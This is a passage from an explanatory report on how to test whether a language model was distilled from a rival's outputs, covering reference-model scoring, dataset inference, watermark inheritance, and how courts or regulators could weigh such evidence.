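The same method appears to have missed a distillation campaign. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, using more exchanges than any other company. Yet Fable 5.2 attributed 89% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B, one of those models, to Alibaba. Alibaba may not have used Claude's answers for that model, or may have used answers about code that left little trace in stories and opinion pieces.

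### Comparison with an earlier version

A test can be more sensitive if the tester has a version of the model from before the suspected distillation. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, take answers written by each possible teacher and measure how surprising each version finds them, using the average of −log p over the tokens. The score for a teacher is

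score = earlier version's average − suspect version's average

Suppose the average for R1's answers falls from 1.2 in the earlier version to 0.8 in the suspect, while the average for Llama's answers falls from 0.9 to 0.8. R1's score is therefore 0.4 and Llama's is 0.1. Training has made R1's writing much more predictable to the suspect, which would be odd if the developer had used Llama's answers and not R1's.

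The method identified the true teacher of all 19 students the researchers trained, and training on only 32 of a teacher's answers was enough to leave a trace. It also identified R1 as the teacher of seven publicly available models. Deciding whether any of the candidates had taught a model was harder, and the method detected 13 of the 19 students on that test. It produced no false positives when it had been calibrated on the same teachers, but five out of 19 when the teacher was not in the calibration set.

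The test also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each token. A tester can compute these for an open-weight model, but a company selling access to a closed model may not reveal them. When Rawat and colleagues used R1's final answers without its written reasoning, the method failed for all seven public models. This is a serious weakness for providers such as OpenAI, which hides its models' full reasoning, although a provider could run the test on its own private copy of that reasoning.

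Jang and colleagues tested this method and the grammar classifier against SCOUT. They adapted the classifier so that it could return no answer. In the table, a false positive means that a method identified one of the remaining candidates as the teacher after the researchers had removed the true one.

| Method | What the tester needs | Teachers found, mathematics | False positives, mathematics | Teachers found, conversation | False positives, conversation |
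|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | Text | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Text | 14 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities and an earlier version | 11 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

Jang and colleagues designed the method that did best in their comparison, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also showed that the results depend heavily on choosing the right earlier version. When they gave Rawat and colleagues' method a version that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1, it identified R1 as the source in only three of the twelve later models. An outsider who doesn't know when the distillation happened could easily choose the wrong version.

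### Training models with and without the disputed text

Often the tester has no earlier version of the model but does have the disputed text. To test whether a developer trained on a particular dataset, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, build two groups of comparison models. They train only one group on the dataset, then check which group the suspect model's answers resemble more.

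The second group is essential. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public collection of 15,000 questions and answers, it produced near-copies of 1,490 answers in the four categories they counted. It had already produced 620 before that training, because many questions have only one natural answer. Someone who found those 620 and had nothing to compare them with might have concluded that OpenAI had used the collection.

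Zhou and colleagues' test for whether a model was trained on a disputed dataset needs only the model's written answers. They report perfect accuracy when the dataset differed statistically from the other data in the test, and only a few misses when the two were alike. The test became unreliable if a developer had used less than half of the dataset.

This approach suits a published collection such as ShareGPT, but a provider could also apply it to its own logs. If Anthropic found that a rival's model behaved like models trained on the exact answers sent to a group of suspicious accounts, it would have connected those accounts to the model. No published study appears to have tried this with a commercial assistant.

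In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) use comparison models to calculate a p-value, the probability that a model with no connection to the teacher would score at least as high as the suspect. In trials with one teacher and one kind of student, their test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which allows false positives for about 2% of independent models. That rate is high for someone who screens hundreds of models. If only 1% of them were distilled, about two thirds of the accusations would be false.

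Tests of descent check whether one model reuses another's weights. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from distillation, and evidence for one can mislead about the other. A model fine-tuned from Llama will resemble Llama even if its developer never trained it on Llama's answers, while a student distilled into a different base model shares no weights with its teacher. Li and colleagues mention that a programmer caught the Chinese company 01.AI using Llama's architecture for its Yi-34B model with two components renamed. That showed where the design came from, but not whether 01.AI had trained on Llama's outputs.

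### Watermarks

A provider can also mark its assistant's answers in advance. In a common scheme, the software uses the last few tokens to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before it picks the next token, then makes the green tokens slightly more probable. The lists change constantly, so a reader notices nothing. Someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens and calculate

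z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens, G is how many are green, and γ is the proportion of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would produce, and the bottom is the usual size of random variation. If half the vocabulary is green and a text of 10,000 tokens contains 5,200 green ones, the surplus is 200, the usual variation is 50, and z is 4. Unmarked text would score that high about three times in 100,000.

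A student trained on marked answers learns to produce the same tokens more often, so its own writing carries a fainter version of the mark. Researchers call this radioactivity. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 marked questions and answers from a Chinese model. They tested the green-list scheme and SynthID-Text, which Google has built into its Gemini chatbots. The table gives typical p-values for a million tokens of the student's writing.

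| Preceding tokens that the rule depends on | Green lists | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵³⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁸⁷ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The evidence of the watermark in the student's text is overwhelming when the watermark's rule depends on one preceding token, but the text is indistinguishable from unmarked text when the rule depends on three. This is because the student rarely sees any particular sequence of three tokens often enough to learn what should follow it. A provider therefore has to choose a simple rule if it wants students to inherit the mark.

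A watermark's main advantage is that the provider can set the false-positive rate by requiring a higher z, instead of estimating the rate from a few dozen models. However, the provider must have watermarked its answers before the distiller collected them. *Watermark Basins* (2026) also points out that an influential test for open-weight models assumed that the tester had the distiller's training text, which a provider investigating a stranger's model would not normally have. Paraphrasing and other countermeasures can also weaken or remove the watermark.

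### In the data, in breach, or the cause

Accusations of distillation often conflate three claims that each need different evidence: that a teacher's outputs were in a student's training data, that the developer obtained those outputs in breach of the provider's terms, and that the outputs caused one of the student's behaviours.

Testing a model can support the claim that it was trained on a provider's outputs. If the provider watermarked its outputs, the watermark is the best evidence. Otherwise, the tester needs comparison models that are as similar as possible to the tested model but were not trained on the disputed text.

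No test of the model can show a breach. Two developers could train the same base model on the same 100,000 Claude answers, in the same order and with the same settings, where one collected the answers through false accounts and the other downloaded them from a public website. The resulting models would be identical, so nothing in their outputs could reveal which developer had lied to Anthropic. To prove a breach, the provider needs evidence from outside the model, such as account records.

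To show that the outputs caused a behaviour, someone has to find out what the student would have done without them. Suppose a student declines 40% of a set of borderline chemistry questions, and its developer retrains it several times without the suspect outputs, changing nothing else. If the new versions decline between 38% and 41%, the student would have behaved much the same without those outputs. If they decline about 12%, the outputs probably caused most of the refusals. The developer has to repeat the training because two runs on identical data can differ by chance.

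Whoever runs the test must also decide what to replace the missing answers with. Removing 200,000 examples and adding nothing would produce a less capable student, which might refuse less often only because it follows instructions badly. Using another assistant's answers avoids this, but the student would pick up that assistant's habits. Tang and Yen handled the problem in their experiment with cautious and reckless teachers by changing only the teacher's attitude to risk. Deleting only the visible refusals would not be a fair comparison, because their students picked up caution even from answers that contained no refusals, and subliminal learning can also pass on traits that are not visible in the data.

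Only the developer has the rest of the training data, so an outsider can't run this experiment exactly. An outsider could instead train a similar open-weight model on Claude's answers and see whether it develops the behaviour. If it did, the accusation would be more plausible, but the result wouldn't establish what happened in the developer's own model.

### Shared chats and common ancestors

Published conversations make all three claims harder to prove. A developer that trained on ShareGPT may have a model that uses ChatGPT's phrasing, and perhaps calls itself ChatGPT, without having broken any promise to OpenAI. If OpenAI also suspects the developer of querying ChatGPT directly, it must compare the model with others whose developers did not query ChatGPT but did train on ShareGPT and on web pages containing ChatGPT's answers. Otherwise the test would detect any exposure to ChatGPT, and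 nearly every developer that trains on recent web text might fail it.

Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from a third. Rawat and colleagues applied their method to three models whose teachers are unknown. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, the strongest candidate teacher was DeepSeek-R1, released that January. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ ranked near the top. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, R1 and the earlier QwQ ranked near the top.

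It is more likely that GPT-OSS and R1 both carry traces of o1 than that OpenAI distilled a Chinese model, which is the literal reading of the last result. OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning, so the method cannot score o1 fairly as a candidate. Rawat and colleagues also had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so they used GPT-2 XL, a much older model. They call the conclusion highly uncertain.

They found another clue in o1's habit of using unusual Unicode characters. Four student models they had trained on o1's answers picked up the habit, and R1 and GPT-OSS showed signs of it. But three of Google's Gemma models, which the researchers had no reason to suspect, also showed it weakly.

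A model can also inherit behaviour indirectly. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, a small company that distils Kimi K3 could end up with a model that writes like Claude and shares some of its priorities. Claude would then be a cause of the small model's behaviour, even though the company never used Claude's answers.

### What a court or regulator could do with the evidence

In an American civil case, the claimant generally has to show that its version is more likely than not. In the invented example, where the model named the provider's assistant, the probability of distillation is only one third, well short of that standard. If account records had already raised the probability to 80%, the same evidence would raise it to 89%. Testing the model is therefore more useful for supporting such records than for replacing them.

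American federal judges who decide whether to admit an expert's method also consider its known error rate. The developer's lawyers would ask how often the test gives a false match for models of similar size that have trained on the same public chats. Nobody knows this rate for leading commercial models, because researchers have no set of them for which they know a match would be false. Most of the measured rates come from a few dozen small student models that the researchers trained themselves. Jang and colleagues warn against treating a match as conclusive evidence of how a developer trained a model. They add that failing to find a teacher model doesn't prove that the developer never used one, since later fine-tuning made some earlier teachers impossible to identify.

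A weaker result can still justify further investigation. A court could rely on it when deciding whether to order the developer to hand over its training records, which might settle the matter. The EU's AI Office could use it to choose which public summaries to check. For example, the classifiers that Desai and colleagues tested attributed nearly all of MiniMax M3's texts to OpenAI, although MiniMax's summary for M3 names no OpenAI model. The summary may still be accurate, but officials could check by asking MiniMax for its records.

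Officials who impose sanctions should be more careful, because a foreign company might have little chance to challenge the test. If they relied on a model's resemblance to Claude, they could put a company that had used only public chats on the same list as one that had opened thousands of false accounts. An accused developer could offer to let a neutral expert inspect its data in confidence and retrain part of the model without the disputed answers. The developer would have to reveal far more than any public summary requires, and the expert would still have to trust that the data were complete.
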